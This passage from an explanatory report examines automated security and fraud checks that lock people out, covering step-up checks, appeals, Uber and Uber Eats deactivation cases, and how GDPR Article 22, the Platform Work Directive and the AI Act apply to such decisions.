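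*Facade* uses peer comparison to remove false alarms. It drops an alarm if enough other people with similar coworkers have opened similar resources at about the same time, so it doesn't help someone whose work no peers share, such as a lone sanctions lawyer. For requests to internal websites and services, the filter cut the number of events analysts had to check to find the first simulated attacks by a factor of more than 20, but it made no noticeable difference for documents. The filter relies on the assumption that taking over several accounts is much harder than taking over one, so colleagues who cooperate could hide each other's activity. Employees can also change who counts as a peer by arranging meetings or reviewing code, though Kantchelian and colleagues expect coworkers to notice unusual attempts.

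### Checks in place of blocks, and appeals

Replacing blocks with step-up checks doesn't change how often the system interrupts each group, but it shortens each interruption. With the 30-second checks and one-hour blocks assumed earlier, the employee with 15 false alarms a year would lose about seven minutes instead of 15 hours. For sensitive resources, an organisation could remove the difference between the groups by requiring the check from everyone, which would take each person almost two hours a year.

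This works only for people who can complete the check. In the tests of Google accounts in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023), an account with no recovery information couldn't get past a challenge. In other tests, supplying a phone number was enough, though according to the study it is doubtful that a random number proves who someone is. A strict check therefore shuts out people who haven't registered a second proof, but relaxing it may let in a thief.

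*Areas of Strategic Visibility* argues that no single design suits everyone and that systems should be able to adapt. An organisation might let people choose between a security key, a phone and a call to a colleague who knows them. But a thief will pick whichever is easiest to fake, so the options need to be about equally strong. Employees could also register their choice in advance, so that a thief can't switch to another during an attack.

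Some people will still need to appeal. Pandey and colleagues' system lists how much each signal contributed to each decision, so an engineer on call can see whether the hour, the device or the number of requests caused a refusal. This speeds up the appeal, but it would also show an intruder what to change before trying again. It is safer to show the full list to the reviewer and give the requester only a general reason.

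An intruder can also appeal, and a reviewer under pressure to answer within minutes may believe a convincing story. The organisation could restore access to ordinary files at once and keep sensitive ones closed until someone has confirmed the person's identity. If the appeal succeeds, the system should add the disputed sign-in to the person's baseline so that the carer who scored 52 doesn't have to appeal again the next evening.

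## Platform workers locked out by automated checks, and European law

Drivers and couriers who get their work through an app lose income as soon as it locks them out, whereas an office worker who can't sign in still earns her salary while she appeals. Some drivers and couriers have gone to court or complained to regulators, and the resulting records show in unusual detail what the software did and what people did.

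*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people who work through apps in the EU at about 43 million. It also cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of that group later cleared their names. These are workers' own reports from one American state, so they don't give an error rate for Europe, but they suggest that wrongful deactivations aren't rare.

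### Uber's fraud signals and its human reviewers

Four Uber drivers who lost their accounts went to court in Amsterdam. Uber's risk team used software to look for signs of fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, explains that Uber deactivated a driver only if two members of the team agreed. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, each of the four received a message about fraudulent activity, but only one message described what the driver had supposedly done. Uber told all of them that the decision was final. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there was no personal contact and that the drivers lost significant income.

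Officially, the software only supplied a risk signal and people made the decision. The Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers on 4 April 2023. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the appeal court found the human reviews were only a symbolic act. Having two reviewers instead of one didn't help Uber, because the court looked at what they had contributed.

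The drivers had asked for information about their data and the decisions, so the case didn't establish whether any of them had committed fraud. They won, but they didn't get the information immediately. According to Eurofound, a court ruled in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply.

A larger case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained to CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch regulator took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for incidents between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains which deactivations the Dutch regulator counted as automated. Sterling's Reuters article, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives Uber's reply.

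| What Uber did | Who decided, according to the regulator or court | Uber's position |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud | Software alone | Suspensions were usually brief |
| Deactivated drivers permanently for low ratings | Software alone | It never automated permanent deactivations |
| Deactivated the four Amsterdam drivers permanently for fraud | Software, with a symbolic human review | It never did this without human review |

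Uber has appealed against the fine, which it calls disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have affected many more people. The regulator hasn't published a total, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

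### Pa Edrissa Manjang's face checks

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. Before they can work, couriers must pass a face check in which software compares a selfie with a stored photo. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* describes the check as a safety feature that Uber introduced to meet its UK licensing requirements.

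Manjang had repeated trouble with the checks. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, telling him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photos, according to his lawyers, Bates Wells. That October he brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation.

Manjang and Uber Eats disagreed about the part people had played in the process. BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024) reports that Uber Eats blamed human error, unrelated to race, rather than the software. According to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case*, Manjang alleged that nobody had reviewed his checks, but the company said that people were involved. He applied to amend his claim three times as Uber Eats disclosed more about the process.

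A judge refused to throw out the claim after a hearing in May 2022. The final hearing was due in November 2024, but the parties settled in March of that year. Manjang received an undisclosed sum. He also got his account back and was still working for Uber Eats when the case settled.

Because the case settled, no tribunal decided whether the software recognised black couriers less reliably, or whether anyone at Uber Eats had looked at his photos. Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*, calls the technology "ethnically-biased". Face checks can make more errors for some groups than others, for the reasons described earlier, but the settlement didn't establish that this one did.

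By contrast, a court in Bologna did rule in 2020 that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised couriers, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The system cut couriers' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. An accurate count of missed shifts can still be a bad basis for access, because it leaves out why people missed them.

### Article 22, condition by condition

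The Dutch cases depend on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so people don't have to object first.

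There has to be a decision, and the Court gave that word a broad meaning in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a person's credit score, and a lender had then refused the person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from either company, since the lender doesn't know how the score was calculated and the agency didn't refuse the loan.

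The same reasoning could cover a company that sells fraud scores to delivery platforms, if the platforms nearly always block people with high scores. It is less clear how this reasoning applies to a supplier like Microsoft, which calculates risk levels on behalf of its customers. The customer is then usually legally responsible for how the system uses its employees' data.

The decision also has to be based solely on automated processing. A company can't avoid this condition just by having someone click "confirm". PPC Land reports that, in draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch regulator argued that reviewers need genuine authority to overrule the software and must do so when warranted.

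One way to test a review is to measure how often the reviewers disagree with the software. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and half of them are innocent. Reviewers who examined the cases properly would clear about 500. If they clear only ten, they are probably copying the software's answer. Clearing ten would be right if 99% of the flags were accurate, so the company also needs to have a sample checked independently to estimate how many flags were wrong.

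Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Ending a contract or refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The Dutch regulator considered Uber's deactivations significant because drivers with blocked accounts couldn't earn money from rides.

A company may still automate a decision that meets all these conditions if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for biometric data used to identify people, such as face scans, where the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

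In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land points out that under the proposed text, a company could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. This change would have affected the case against Uber.

### A step-up check, an hour's block and a permanent deactivation

Software alone makes the first two of these decisions, so for them the answer depends on the effect:

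| Situation | Solely automated? | Significant effect? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee has to touch a security key | Yes | No, if she can do it in seconds | Normally not |
| The system blocks an employee from office email for an hour | Yes | Usually not, since she is still paid | Probably not |
| A platform permanently deactivates a driver | Depends on the review | Yes, the driver loses income | Yes, unless a person really decides |

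The first two answers can change with the circumstances. A face check takes seconds for most couriers, but Manjang lost his work because of repeated failures. For someone who can't pass, the check amounts to a refusal. An hour without email might also matter a great deal to someone who misses a job application deadline because of it.

The regulator counted Uber's fraud suspensions as significant even though Uber described them as usually brief. An hour's suspension on a Friday evening may cost a driver much of the week's profit, whereas the office worker locked out for an hour loses no pay. The courts may have to decide in Uber's appeal whether a very short suspension would still count as significant.

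The table also shows a gap in the protection that Article 22 gives employees. During the Microsoft lockouts of April 2025, a false alert may have kept many people from their work for a morning, but the effect on most of them was probably too small for the article to apply. Better safeguards for them therefore depended on whether their employers had their own reasons to want them.

### A person has to decide

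The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) has a simpler rule for people who work through apps. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker doesn't have to prove that the effect was significant, and the platform can't rely on a contract or consent to automate the decision.

The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. The people who oversee the system need the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. If Uber's reviews in the Amsterdam case were as symbolic as the court found, they would probably fail this requirement too.

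The rule is harder to follow when someone has stolen an account. A thief who takes over a driver's account at 03:00 may be picking up passengers ten minutes later, so the platform would need someone on duty who can suspend it. The platform could also require a fresh sign-in with a second proof of identity, which stops most thieves who have only a password. It is unclear under the Directive whether this counts as restricting the account.

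The Directive bans platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's faces. It allows them to compare a selfie with the same person's earlier photo, so it wouldn't stop the kind of check that Manjang failed. However, a person would have to decide whether to remove him.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), which is based on reporting by EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft law.

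A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. A driver in Berlin whose account is suspended by software therefore still has to rely mainly on the GDPR, which applies directly throughout the EU. The UK has left the EU, so the Directive doesn't cover couriers like Manjang.

### Monitoring workers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI intended to make decisions about ending work contracts, to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour, or to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers. Systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt from this classification, unless they profile people.

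Software that recommends which drivers to deactivate fits this description well. Security tools are harder to classify. *Facade*, Google's system for finding staff who misuse their access, evaluates what employees do, so a similar tool in Europe might well fit it too. A sign-in check that only verifies that the right person is using the account has a different purpose, even though it also learns from behaviour. The Act excludes face checks that only confirm someone's identity from its high-risk biometric category, but using the results to end contracts may still fall under the employment category.

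Providers' duties include keeping logs, testing accuracy and designing the system so that people can oversee it. Employers have to inform workers before using such a system. These duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of high-risk systems. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so some workers may wait longer for these protections.

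### Explanations that fraudsters can use

Companies object that explaining a fraud check teaches people how to get around it. Suppose a platform suspends drivers who take a route at least 30% longer than necessary on five trips in a week. If it tells a driver this, he can pad four trips a week, or pad all of them by 29%. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, made a similar argument in Amsterdam, saying that disclosure would undermine security and expose trade secrets. The Court of Appeal rejected this and upheld the drivers' right to data, including the data behind Ola's "fraud probability scores".

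The objection is partly right, since Hana needed to know which fields mattered before she could fool the network. But an honest driver can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. If he learns which five trips looked suspicious, he can point out that a bridge was closed or that a passenger asked for a detour. A list of trips is also much less useful to a fraudster than knowing the limits of 30% and five trips.

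In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice set out how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result.

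The words "actually applied" could be a problem for companies that explain a neural network using a decision tree that only imitates the network. Telling someone how different data would have changed the result can also reveal the limit a fraudster wants to know.

The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. This procedure protects the company better than full disclosure would, but it is slow for a driver who has no income in the meantime.

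Giving the requester only a general reason and showing the full list to a reviewer, as suggested earlier, therefore suits a step-up check but not a deactivation. Three of the four Amsterdam drivers got little more than the word "fraud". A better notice would list the trips, explain in plain language what looked wrong with them, and name someone who can reverse the decision. It should also mention the right to human intervention, because nearly two in five Dutch residents don't know they have it, according to a survey by the Dutch regulator that PPC Land cites.
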